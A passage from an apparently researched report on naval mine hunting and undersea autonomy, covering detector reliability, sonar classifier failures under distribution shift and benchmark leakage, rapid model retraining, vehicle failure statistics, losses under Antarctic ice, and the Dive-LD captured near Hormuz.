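Missed mines are more dangerous than false alarms because the commander may not know about them. Suppose a search finds 18 mines and the Navy's planning software uses a detection rate of 90 per cent. The commander will conclude that there were 20 mines and that two are left. If the detector finds only 60 per cent, there were 30, and 12 are still in the water. DOT&E expected this kind of error because the detector and its operator found a smaller share of mines than the planning software predicted.

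The Navy nevertheless declared the detector ready for use in November 2016, without a full operational test. Five months earlier, DOT&E had concluded that a helicopter carrying it would not be effective in combat. The Navy had also moved money meant for near-term improvements to other uses, according to DOT&E.

The detector is now part of the mine-hunting equipment on the littoral combat ships that replaced four older minesweepers in Bahrain in 2025. It was included in the equipment's operational test in 2022, according to a U.S. Navy fact file, but the test office regards that test as incomplete. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, published in March 2026, reports that the Navy has supplied some fleet data, but not enough to show whether the detector is effective. The Navy's programme office does not plan to carry out the missing evaluation.

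That month, Iran was reportedly laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) cites Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University, who said the ships' detection systems had both overcounted and undercounted mines in clear water off southern California. The article quotes no figures from him. The ships also hunt mines with a sonar towed by an uncrewed boat, so the laser may not have caused all the errors.

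Others were more confident. Mike Sparks, a retired captain who commanded a minesweeper in the Persian Gulf, told the same outlet that he had once doubted the new equipment but now expected it to succeed. The Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, also defended it in Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026). They may be right about its performance in good conditions, where the laser has met its requirements. In murkier water, a commander would have no tested detection rate for estimating how many mines a search had missed.

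## Learned sonar classifiers in unfamiliar waters

The laser mine detector met its requirements only in favourable water. Sonar software that learns from examples has a similar but broader problem, because its test score applies only to ships, seabeds and equipment like those in the examples. In other conditions, its accuracy can fall without any sign on the operator's display.

### How a network learns to name a ship or a mine

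Many recent sonar classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands or millions of adjustable values called parameters. To build one that identifies types of ship by their sound, engineers cut underwater recordings into clips of a few seconds and label each clip with a class, such as "tug" or "tanker". They usually convert each clip into a spectrogram, a picture that shows how loud each frequency is over time. The network calculates a probability for each class from this picture.

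At first the probabilities are little better than guesses. Training improves them by reducing a measure of error called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the network gives a clip of a tug a 20 per cent probability of being a tug, the loss is 1.61. At 80 per cent, it is 0.22. A computer works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it:

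θ ← θ − λ∇L

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the slope of the loss and λ for the step size. The computer goes through the whole collection many times. Engineers then measure the network's accuracy on clips they kept out of training.

Mine recognition classifiers are trained in the same way, on patches of sonar images that people have labelled as mines or harmless objects. Side-scan sonar sends pulses to both sides of a vehicle and builds an image of the seabed from the echoes. A mine on flat sand typically appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow behind it.

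The network uses whatever features separated the labels in training, and many of these depend on the surroundings. Temperature and depth change the speed of sound, which bends its path through the water. In shallow water, a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) picks up a ship's noise together with its echoes from the surface and the bottom. *BenthicDINO* (2026), a paper on side-scan sonar, explains that sonar images also vary because echoes weaken with distance, the equipment often corrects for this imperfectly, and operators change the brightness during a survey. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) draws on experience at SeeByte, a company that makes software for mine-hunting vehicles. It adds that marine growth and currents alter an object's appearance, and that a textured seabed can hide a real target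 or produce a false one.

### Shift, chance, leakage and deception

Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability of meeting input *x* with label *y* in the training data, and *q*(*x*, *y*) the corresponding probability when the classifier is in use. Distribution shift means that *p* and *q* differ. Sometimes only the mix of labels changes, as when a war makes torpedoes more common. In other cases, the inputs for a given label change, as when tankers in a new strait sound different from those in the training set.

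Test scores contain random error even when nothing has shifted. A network that is right 90 per cent of the time will usually score within two points of 90 in a test of 1,000 independent clips. A larger test narrows that margin but does not correct for a shift. If the network is right only 60 per cent of the time at a new site, testing it on a million more clips from the old site would only give a more precise estimate of its accuracy at the old site.

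Data leakage is a flaw in how a classifier is tested. It often arises when engineers cut recordings into clips and then split the clips at random, so that clips of the same ship end up in both the training set and the test set. The network can then score well by matching that ship's individual sound, or the background noise of that day, without having learned what ships of one type, such as tankers, have in common. Leakage is easily mistaken for distribution shift because the network's accuracy seems to drop at sea, even though it was never that accurate on new ships.

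An opponent can deceive a sonar classifier by manipulating its input. A submarine might change how it sounds, or a minelayer might pick mines that resemble rocks. An opponent who finds a weakness in the classifier can exploit it every time, whereas an ordinary change of seabed affects the classifier's strengths and weaknesses alike. Average accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to performance against deception, and retraining helps only until the opponent changes tactics again.

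### Leakage in the ship-sound benchmarks

Researchers commonly test ship classifiers on two public collections. DeepShip holds 47 hours of sound from 265 cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs in the Strait of Georgia, off western Canada. ShipsEar holds about three hours recorded near Vigo, Spain. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 99 per cent accuracy on both.

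Other work suggests that scores like this depend heavily on how researchers divide the data. Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, also reached 99 per cent on ShipsEar, but could not trace which clips came from which recording. On DeepShip, they then kept each recording entirely in training or entirely in testing. When they tried to reproduce a published score of 95.13 per cent with this split, their network learned the training data almost perfectly but scored 62.13 per cent on the held-back recordings. They could not isolate the cause of the gap because the original publication left out some details of its method.

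Separate recordings can still come from the same ship, so *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) kept every ship's recordings together. The table compares DeepShip results under the different rules. ResNet18 and Swin are networks designed for ordinary images.

| Shared between training and test | Source | Network | Accuracy on DeepShip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably recordings and ships | Huang and colleagues | ResNet18 | 95.9% |
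| Ships only | Soti and colleagues | ResNet18 | 62.1% |
| Ships only | Hashemi and colleagues | Swin | 68.5–71.0% |
| Neither | Hashemi and colleagues | Swin | 58.3–58.8% |

The first row includes "probably" because the split is inferred from the numbers of clips. In the data Huang and colleagues used, every class divides almost exactly 80/10/10, which would be unlikely if they had kept each recording's clips together, since recordings differ in length. The studies also prepared their data differently, so the split may not explain the whole gap between rows.

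Hashemi and colleagues tested the same network with and without ships shared between the training and test data, which makes their comparison cleaner. On DeepShip, however, the score without shared ships varied by about eight points between splits, not much less than the drop itself. On VTUAD, another Canadian collection, the score fell more sharply, from 88.8 to 41.6 per cent, but the version they used has only 93 ships, five of them tankers. The firmest result comes from a version of their own collection with 3,175 ships, where accuracy fell from 82.6 to 66.5 per cent without shared ships, and the lower figure varied by only about one point.

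Readers of older papers often can't correct for leakage between training and test data. Xie, Ren and Xu (2024), in *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition*, found that almost none of the earlier studies listed which recordings they used for training and which for testing. DeepShip also has no recordings of empty sea, so some researchers took them from another collection. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) points out that a network can then tell "ship" from "no ship" by the microphone's characteristics.

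A test that uses only new ships may be too strict for a harbour that the same ferries use every day. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) instead splits the DeepShip recordings by date, using those up to November 2017 for training and later ones for testing. Almost 60 per cent of the test samples came from ships that were not in the training data. A harbour monitor's accuracy would probably lie between the two figures, but a navy listening for a submarine it has never recorded needs the one from the test on new ships only.

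### From Canada to Spain

Huang and colleagues also tested a real shift between datasets. They trained networks on DeepShip and applied them, without further training, to recordings of passenger ships in ShipsEar, a Spanish dataset. Three versions of ResNet scored 92 to 96 per cent on DeepShip but only 59 to 68 per cent on five-second clips from ShipsEar. A fourth network, first trained on 300,000 hours of human speech, fell from 99.3 to 80.3 per cent, but scored 96.7 per cent when given each full recording.

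Leakage may explain much of the ResNets' apparent steep drop in accuracy in new waters. Their scores in Spain are close to those of similar networks on new recordings from the Canadian strait. No leakage-free Canadian score exists for the same ResNets, so it is unclear how much accuracy they lost because of the move to Spain.

The speech network's lead over the other three is more informative, since all four were tested on the same Spanish recordings. Its 96.7 per cent accuracy is imprecise, however, because there were only 30 full recordings. It classified 29 correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 83 per cent. Every ship in the test was also a passenger ship, so a network that labelled everything "passenger" would have scored 100 per cent. The test could not show how many Spanish tugs or fishing boats the speech network would have classified as passenger ships.

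### Mines at an unseen site

*Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) tested networks on images from regions that were not in their training data. Synthetic aperture sonar combines echoes from successive positions of a moving vehicle to produce a sharper picture. The researchers had 500,000 image patches from three regions with different seabeds and ocean conditions. They trained each network on two regions and tested it on the third, repeating this until every region had served as the test.

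The networks were scored by average precision. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and average precision combines it across all the thresholds an operator might choose. A score of 100 means the network ranked every target above every harmless object. All the networks classified the training images almost perfectly, but at the unseen sites their average precision ranged from 55.4 for a very small network from earlier research to 89.5 for a large one called ResNeXt-152.

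Moore and colleagues do not give a score for new images from the training sites, so the shortfall could come partly from the difficulty of the task rather than the change of place. Two features of the test could also make the results too favourable. The researchers chose each network's settings by its average score across the same three regions, so the "unseen" region had some influence on the design. They also removed harmless objects until about four remained for each target, whereas the validation set they used to check the training had 159 for each target. At that ratio, a larger share of the alerts would be false.

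### Training for more variety

Networks can perform better at new sites if they are first trained on a larger and more varied collection of images, which is called pretraining. Moore and colleagues tested this with the network ResNet50. Its average precision was 57.4 without pretraining and 67.8 after pretraining on ordinary photographs. Pretraining on radar images (65.7) or medical-style ultrasound images (62.8) helped less, although both look more like sonar. The researchers suspect that the size and variety of the photograph collection explain its advantage.

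Sonar images can also work well for pretraining. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) reports that a model pretrained on 1,170 unlabelled sonar images matched or beat a large general image model at classifying mine-like objects. But further sonar pretraining could make an already strong model worse. For *ONCship*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) collected 4,521 hours of ship recordings from six Canadian stations. A model pretrained on these and a general sound library scored 62.45 per cent on DeepShip, and the benefit of pretraining varied between datasets.

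In the UniqueShip experiments, doubling the number of ships in the training data raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by only about one. If the gain from adding ships held at that rate, raising the best network's accuracy from 66.5 to 90 per cent would take more than nine doublings, or about two million ships.

Engineers can add some variety to training data artificially. Moore and colleagues added zoomed and rotated copies of their training images, which raised the average precision of one network, Swin-Base, from 75.9 to 85.1. Another, ConvNeXt-Base, gained less than half a point. The BenthicDINO researchers imitated sonar faults by changing the brightness and fading the far edge of an image to between 30 and 70 per cent of its strength. Their network then produced very similar numerical representations of altered versions of the same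 patch, with a mean similarity of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect match. They had used the same kinds of alteration in training, so the result is little evidence of how the network would handle other faults. *Syn2Real Domain Generalization for Underwater Mine-like Object Detection Using Side-Scan Sonar* (2024) uses synthetic images for detecting mine-like objects, for which real examples are scarce.

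### Refusing to classify

A network trained on DeepShip has to divide its probability among four kinds of ship (cargo ship, passenger ship, tanker and tug), so it would classify the sound of a submarine as one of these. One remedy is to let it leave a sound unclassified and pass the contact to a person.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 contacts are familiar and the network classifies 90 per cent of those correctly, but gets the other 200 wrong because they belong to none of its classes. It makes 280 mistakes. Now suppose a filter refers 80 per cent of the unfamiliar contacts to a person, along with a random 10 per cent of the familiar ones. The network's mistakes fall to 112, and the person has to judge 240 contacts, including 72 that the network would have got right.

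It is hard to build a filter that withholds a classifier's answers about unfamiliar objects. The simplest filter withholds any answer with a low probability, but a network can assign a high probability to an object unlike anything in its training data. Other filters examine the calculations inside the network. Null space analysis, for example, measures how much of an input lies in directions that those calculations ignore. The survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) reports that this method picked out unknown objects in sonar data better than two alternatives did. How many unfamiliar mines such a filter would fail to flag at a given site depends on how closely they resemble familiar ones, so a navy could not assume that a rate measured on other objects would apply there.

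The evidence is thinner for ship sounds. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) addresses the task of identifying an individual ship or reporting that it is new. It reports finding no earlier study that had fully tested this on public data with separate ships and separate passages.

Guerneve and colleagues look for areas where the classifier performs poorly instead of flagging single contacts. Their software inserts simulated objects, with realistic echoes and shadows, at random positions in the sonar image a vehicle has just recorded. It runs the classifier on the altered image, records the misses, and repeats the process to build a map of detection rates. In their example, detection was poor among marine growth and worsened with distance. The vehicle can then go back over the areas of poor detection at the end of its mission without waiting for an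 operator.

This directly addresses the commander's problem with missed mines, since it estimates the detection rate on the actual seabed, but it has limits. Guerneve and colleagues demonstrated the return visits on a simulated mission. They also found that the difficulty of a patch of seabed depends on the direction of approach, so a full map needs two passes at right angles. The map covers only the kinds of object that engineers have modelled, so an enemy mine of an unknown shape could be hard to detect in an area marked as easy.

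### What carries over to naval systems

Scores on public benchmarks do not show how often a navy's fielded sonar classifiers are wrong. Navies have secret recordings and large hydrophone arrays, and their operators can compare a sonar contact with radar and intelligence, all of which should help. But a warship may have to pick out a distant vessel among several, while UniqueShip covers only ships within two kilometres and leaves out any clip with a second ship nearby. A navy may also have many hours of sound from only a few enemy submarines, and extra hours from the same vessels were the less useful kind of data in the UniqueShip experiments.

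A military classifier that has correctly identified familiar submarines could be relying on the sounds of those individual vessels, just as a civilian classifier can rely on the sound of a particular tug. Only a test on vessels or sites outside the training data can rule this out, and the size of any drop in accuracy has to be measured on the military system itself.

The US Navy treats the problem as real. An official at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, told Bloomberg that the Red Sea floor looks different from the one off Hawaii and that "your AI has to adapt to a different ocean" (report carried by gCaptain, 2024). ExecutiveBiz reports that in the autumn of 2022 the unit hired five companies for Project AMMO, an effort to build tools for retraining and tracking the models on the Navy's undersea vehicles.

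### How quickly the Navy can update a model

In Project AMMO's best-known result, the Navy cut the time needed to update its models by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days, at an exercise in autumn 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. A Navy officer quoted by Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, described a cycle in which the Navy gathered sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned the updated versions to the operators.

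The Navy has since spent much more on the project. Domino received $16.5 million in 2025, as the work was expanding beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In April 2026, while American forces were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million. A Domino executive said that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in Hormuz "in a week rather than a year" (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*).

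That is a company's estimate, and neither it nor the 97 per cent figure measures accuracy. Retraining the model in a week also requires labelled images of Iranian mines, or good simulations of them. Without these, the first vehicles into the strait would have to collect the images while using the old model.

Domino's software also lets the Navy monitor how its models perform in the field and correct their failures. This should work better for false alarms than for missed mines. When a diver inspects a reported mine and finds a barrel, the Navy gets a corrected label, but a missed mine produces no report to check. The Navy would learn of it only by searching the same area again with another sensor or a human analyst. Another difficulty is tracking which models suit which environments, which an official in the Navy's programme office called "an ongoing challenge" in GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs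 Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*.

The US Navy has tested even faster updates for submarine hunting. During the RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii in the summer of 2026, two Navy helicopters dropped floating hydrophones and used SensorMAX, a Lockheed Martin classifier, to analyse the sound. When the system picked up a new target, operators labelled its noise, retrained the model and sent the update to the helicopters by radio. *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (Naval Today, 2026) cites the company as saying that each round of retraining took less than five minutes, but gives no accuracy figures.

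Rapid retraining could help against a submarine that has just changed its sound, but it leaves little time to catch a wrong label before the model learns it, or to check that the model still recognises older targets. If operators test the update on the same submarine an hour later, they repeat the mistake of the leaky benchmarks. A high score would show that the model can find that submarine again that day, which may be all the crew needs, but not that it could recognise another submarine of the same class.

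## Breakdown and loss of undersea vehicles

A mine classifier cannot complete a search if the vehicle carrying it breaks down. In 2016 the US Navy cancelled its Remote Minehunting System after about two decades of development, largely because the vehicles kept failing. Vehicles can also be lost. Civilian scientists have lost underwater vehicles beneath Antarctic ice, and Iran has picked up an American underwater vehicle near the Strait of Hormuz.

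A mission failure is a fault that stops a vehicle from completing its task, even if the vehicle returns undamaged. A vehicle loss means the owner never gets the vehicle back. Loss of contact means the vehicle and its operators can no longer exchange messages. Any of these can happen without the others. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) may be out of contact for most of a successful mission. The team that lost a British AUV under the ice in 2005 knew exactly where it was.

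### Why outsiders can do little about a fault

Seawater conducts electricity, so it quickly absorbs radio waves. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026), a paper on communication networks, puts the underwater range of radio and light at only tens of metres. Sound can travel tens of kilometres, but it carries 1 to 10 kilobits per second. It is also slow, taking about 0.67 seconds per kilometre, according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026).

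If a vehicle ten kilometres away develops a fault, its acoustic warning takes about seven seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another seven. An operator can often tolerate that delay, but the low data rate is a harder problem. At 5 kilobits per second, a one-megabyte sonar image takes about 27 minutes to send. The operator can receive a few readings, such as depth and battery charge, but not the full record that might distinguish a jammed fin from a faulty depth sensor. A vehicle that surfaces can use radio, but a vehicle under ice cannot surface, and one near an enemy coast may reveal its position by doing so.

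### The Remote Minehunting System

The Remote Minehunting System should have avoided much of this difficulty. Its diesel-powered vehicle ran partly submerged, close enough to the surface to use radio, and towed a sonar at greater depth. Operators on a littoral combat ship controlled the vehicle through a short-range link or a slower one that reached beyond the horizon. It could also search on its own and record sonar data on a hard drive for the crew to examine after recovering the vehicle.

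Crews still often lost contact with their vehicles. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that vehicle failures left the crew unable to control a vehicle's movements four times during a trial aboard USS Independence from April to August 2015. Once, the short-range link failed and the crew tried to recover the vehicle using the long-range link. The attempt caused damage that took months to repair. Another time, the crew lost contact during a launch, and the ship returned to port with the vehicle hanging from its crane.

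The crew launched vehicles 24 times during the trial and recovered them 18 times. Support boats towed the vehicle to port the other six times, and a ship in a real minefield might have no such boats nearby. The four vehicles together spent 94 hours hunting mines, about five hours a week. Technicians ashore did more than 4,000 hours of maintenance over six months to support roughly that much work. The sonar also produced false mine contacts.

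Most of the breakdowns had little to do with the vehicle's own decisions. Defense News, which obtained a memo by the test office's director, Michael Gilmore, listed faulty depth sensors, throttle and power failures, and computers that failed to connect. These still count as automation failures, because the vehicle did not meet its specification. Removing the crew also made small faults more serious, because nobody was aboard to fix a leaking hose or restart a computer at sea, as sailors on a crewed minesweeper can.

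### How the Navy's figures became too high

The Navy required the vehicle to run for an average of 75 hours between mission failures. From September 2014 to August 2015, the system ran for 568 hours and had 31 such failures, 25 of them in the vehicle. The average time between failures was therefore 18.3 hours for the whole system and 22.7 hours for the vehicle. A vehicle that met the requirement would have failed about eight times.

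The Navy had been reporting much better results. The table compares the Navy's and DOT&E's estimates of the hours between mission failures for successive versions of the vehicle.

| Version and test data | Navy | DOT&E |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, up to 2010 | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| 4.2, autumn 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 |
| 6.0, partial results in August 2015 | 39 | 25.0 |

DOT&E's count showed no statistically detectable improvement from the Navy's upgrades. Even by the Navy's own count, the newest version was less reliable than the one the Navy had set out to improve.

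The Navy's claims of improvement rested partly on easy tests and lenient counting rules. In early 2013 the contractor ran the vehicle from the shore in calm conditions, which spared it the strain of being lifted in and out of the sea by a ship. According to DOT&E, the operating hours included time when analysts were reviewing data and the vehicle was not running. The rules also allowed extra maintenance if it took less than two hours, and excluded several failures that would have ended a real mission. DOT&E concluded that these tests had inflated the vehicle's reliability by at least a factor of two. The tests that autumn, also run from the shore, were more realistic, but the Navy again counted analysis time and missed several critical failures. This helps explain the gap in the middle row.

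The way hours and failures are counted can determine whether a vehicle meets a reliability requirement. A hypothetical vehicle that runs for 100 hours and has four mission failures averages 25 hours between failures. If its owner also counts 60 hours of data analysis as operating time and leaves out two of the failures, the average rises to 80 hours, and the vehicle passes a 75-hour requirement.

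A Navy spokesman defended the decision to continue, telling Defense Daily that the service was "testing, learning and fixing" before delivery, as the acquisition process intended. In 2015 the Navy acknowledged that the vehicles failed too often but said they could still accomplish their missions. The trial gave little support for that claim, because one ship with four vehicles worked at less than a tenth of the planned pace.

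In August 2015 Gilmore urged the Pentagon not to report the Navy's reliability estimates to Congress. The two senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, John McCain and Jack Reed, also wrote to express concern, and the Navy ordered an independent review. The Navy cancelled the programme in early 2016. DOT&E reported that the Navy had by then concluded that relying on shore-based results had given it "a false sense" of the vehicle's maturity and led it to send the vehicle to sea too soon. The Navy turned to other ways of hunting mines, including an uncrewed boat that could tow the sonar.

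### What a mean time between failures implies

A mean of 75 hours does not promise 75 hours of trouble-free work. Suppose that the risk of failure is the same in every hour. If *M* is the mean time between mission failures, the chance of getting through a short interval Δ*t* is 1 − Δ*t*/*M*. Multiplying these chances together over a mission of *t* hours gives, as the intervals become very short:

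R(*t*) = exp(−*t*/*M*)

Here R(*t*) is the probability of completing the mission without a failure. Only 37 per cent of missions as long as the mean time between failures would finish without one. For a 24-hour mission, the formula gives the following results.

| Mean time between mission failures | Source of the figure | Chance of completing 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 213.7 hours | Navy estimate for the vehicle, June 2013 | 89% |
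| 75 hours | Requirement | 73% |
| 22.7 hours | Vehicle, 2014–15 tests | 35% |
| 18.3 hours | Whole system, 2014–15 tests | 27% |

The tests were long enough to make the last figure fairly firm. DOT&E's 80 per cent confidence interval for the system's mean runs from 14.4 to 23.6 hours, which corresponds to a chance of success between 19 and 36 per cent. Carrying a spare would not help enough. If two systems each had a 27 per cent chance of success and failed independently, there would be a 47 per cent chance that at least one completed the mission.

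The results of the 2015 trial roughly match the formula. The system's mean was 15.6 hours, and a vehicle spent an average of 9.4 hours away from the ship per launch. At those values, the formula predicts success on 13 of 24 launches, and the vehicle came back with at least some of its data on 15. The match is approximate because missions varied in length and a vehicle could fail and still bring back some data.

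The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that risk is constant. If most faults occur during launch and recovery, a long mission is safer than the formula implies, because it includes only one launch and one recovery. Records from civilian AUVs allow a better test of this assumption.

### Faults in two civilian fleets

Autosub, a British research AUV, made 240 missions between 1996 and 2000, covering 2,994 kilometres. Griffiths, Millard and colleagues, in *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, counted 64 faults. Human error was the largest category, mostly ordinary mistakes in operating the vehicle. Failures rarely involved the vehicle's autonomy.

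To see whether the risk stayed constant, they fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, in which *x* is the distance travelled:

R(*x*) = exp(−(*x*/α)^β)

The constant α sets the typical distance to a fault. The risk per kilometre is constant if β is 1, falls as the mission goes on if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1.

For all faults together, β was 0.68. A vehicle starting a 150-kilometre mission had a 40 per cent chance of a fault. If it completed the first ten kilometres without one, the chance of a fault on the rest of the mission was 35 per cent. About two percentage points of that drop come from the shorter distance left, and the remainder from having escaped the early faults. The team therefore recommended tracking a vehicle at the start of an unescorted mission, while the ship can still call it back.

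For the seven missions on which a fault would probably have caused the loss of the vehicle under ice, however, β was 1.21, so the risk rose with distance. This result depended on two long missions in which Autosub hit the seabed while following its contours. Without them, the risk was almost constant. These collisions are also the clearest exceptions to the finding about autonomy, since the vehicle was steering itself at the time.

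A high fault count can also make vehicles seem less reliable than they are. Griffiths, Brito and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability of Two REMUS-100 AUVs Based on Fault Log Analysis*, studied two small vehicles that a Californian university used mainly in coastal waters. In 189 missions the operators logged 507 faults or incidents, one for every 1.28 hours of running. Yet they judged 173 of the missions successful and lost neither vehicle. Seven kinds of minor problem, such as a noisy depth sensor or a delay in diving, accounted for 92 per cent of the entries.

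If each of the 16 unsuccessful missions counts as one failure, the mean time between failures is about 41 hours, which is better than the Remote Minehunting System's 18.3. The comparison is rough because the two vehicles had easier tasks than the Remote Minehunting System and the university did not use DOT&E's definition of a failure. Because definitions differ, a figure for "time between faults" means little unless the source states which faults count.

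Later results for the same type of vehicle are better still. In February 2026 the Australian Maritime College and the manufacturer, HII, announced that one REMUS 100 had made 935 deployments in seven years with two days of downtime from material faults (*Australian Maritime College, HII Celebrate Near-Perfect REMUS 100 Reliability*, Marine Technology News, 2026). Both organisations have an interest in the result, and downtime measures time under repair, not the number of failed missions. Still, the record suggests that a mature, simple vehicle with an experienced team can run for years without serious trouble.

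### Losses under ice

Whether a fault leads to a loss depends heavily on where it happens. Many AUVs respond to an emergency by dropping a weight and floating up. In open water the crew can then find the vehicle by radio or satellite, but under an ice shelf the vehicle ends up pinned against the ice.

Autosub2 became trapped beneath the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf, in 2005. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, the team knew its exact position from its beacon but had no way to reach it. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely to have caused the loss. The inquiry put the probability that the original fault arose in manufacture or assembly at 52 per cent, and in maintenance at 25 per cent. These findings are judgements, because nobody could examine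 the vehicle. The inquiry also criticised the centre's management because it had no formal procedure for assessing technical risk.

The centre introduced a risk assessment process for the successor vehicle, Autosub3, before sending it under the Pine Island Glacier in 2009. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how outside specialists reviewed faults from earlier missions and estimated the chance that each would lead to a loss. For the average fault, their estimates ranged from 0.2 to 7 per cent in open water and from 7 to 39 per cent under an ice shelf.

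These judgements implied a 53 to 86 per cent chance of losing the vehicle on the missions the scientists wanted. The centre's director had set a limit of 20 per cent. The team calculated that it could meet this limit by redesigning a faulty fin motor and monitoring the vehicle for the first 43 kilometres, before it went under the ice.

Autosub3 narrowly survived the campaign, covering 510 kilometres under the ice. On one mission its collision avoidance failed after 55 kilometres and the vehicle hit the ice. The centre's own experts put the chance of loss from such a fault at 58 per cent. The vehicle got out, and the team repaired it and estimated a 9 per cent risk of loss for two further missions, both of which succeeded. Two successes cannot confirm that estimate, since they would also be likely if the true risk were 30 per cent. The procedure was useful because it made the team decide beforehand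 how much risk to accept and gave them a reason to change the plan.

Good procedures do not remove the risk of losing a vehicle. In February 2024 the University of Gothenburg's AUV Ran failed to return from under another Antarctic ice shelf. Ran had already worked successfully in Antarctica, according to the university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. Searches with acoustic equipment, a helicopter and drones found nothing, according to ITGC, the research collaboration studying the nearby Thwaites Glacier. The team therefore also lost the evidence of what had gone wrong.

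### Diagnosing a fault without help

An undersea vehicle that cannot contact its operators needs a way to decide whether to continue after a fault. Engineers usually program a response to each fault they foresee, but this does not cover unforeseen faults. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026) tests whether language models could handle those. Its example comes from real incidents in which a battery slid forward inside an AUV and tipped its nose down.

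In the simulation, the vehicle's centre of gravity moved forward by either half a centimetre or five centimetres. The tail fins could correct only the smaller shift, so the right decision was to continue after a small shift and to drop the vehicle's weight and surface after a large one. Four models each read the sensor data, ranked possible causes and wrote a new mission plan, for a total of 480 trials.

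GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four at diagnosis, listed the true cause among its top three in 85 to 90 per cent of trials. It correctly aborted every time the larger shift happened while the vehicle was cruising at a level depth, but in only 33 per cent of trials when the same shift happened during a planned descent. A descending vehicle is supposed to point down and get deeper, so the fault looked much like normal behaviour.

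One of the smaller models, gemma4, aborted every trial. It therefore handled every severe fault correctly but also abandoned every mission it could have completed. Its score on severe faults alone would not have shown these unnecessary aborts.

The experiment covered one kind of fault in simulation, so it does not give a failure rate for vehicles at sea. A vehicle out of contact would also have to run its model on board, where power is scarce, and all three models small enough to do so were worse at finding the cause. For now, the operators' main chance to prevent a loss comes before the vehicle goes out of contact, when they choose the route, set the abort conditions and watch the first few kilometres.

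### Orca and the difference between late and unreliable

An acquisition failure occurs when a programme delivers late, over budget or with equipment that no longer meets the need, whereas an automation failure occurs while the machine is running. The Remote Minehunting System suffered both, because the Navy bought and tested it badly and the vehicles then broke down at sea.

The public evidence on Orca, the US Navy's Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle, is mostly about its acquisition. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, an unclassified summary of a secret report from March 2025. In it, GAO criticised the Navy for fixing the requirements for Orca and a large drone ship early, as it would for a traditional ship. GAO links the resulting problems to long delays and to vehicles that are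 less relevant by the time they arrive.

GAO traces the wider problem to the Navy's organisation. Senior leaders and their priorities kept changing. Uncrewed vehicles also competed for money with submarines and aircraft carriers, which left little for sensors and software that several kinds of vehicle could share. These findings date from March 2025. Later that year, the Navy made a single executive responsible for buying uncrewed systems, which may address some of the criticism.

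The summary does not indicate how often Orca breaks down or makes a wrong decision. Its delays therefore do not show that its automation is unsafe, and earlier delivery would not show that it works. GAO recommends developing such vehicles in repeated steps, with requirements that change as the vehicles demonstrate what they can do. The Remote Minehunting System shows why those demonstrations need to be measured accurately. The Navy upgraded it in steps, but judged several of the upgrades by figures that were far too favourable.

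### The Dive-LD near the Strait of Hormuz

The best documented recent military loss is a Dive-LD, an AUV nearly six metres long made by the American company Anduril. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had "trapped" it at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. A Pentagon spokesperson said it had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, according to Baird Maritime's *Iran says it captured US underwater drone; Pentagon cites glitch*. In DefenseScoop's *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*, a source at US Central Command also said the vehicle, an older model, was already defective.

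The accounts agree that Iran ended up with the vehicle but differ on whether Iranian forces stopped it or merely collected it, and each side has a reason to prefer its own version. The War Zone's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* reports that Iranian pictures showed the vehicle largely intact. Its condition fits a breakdown better than an attack but does not rule out a net or a tow. The American statements do not identify the fault, which could have been anything from a dead battery to a navigation software error.

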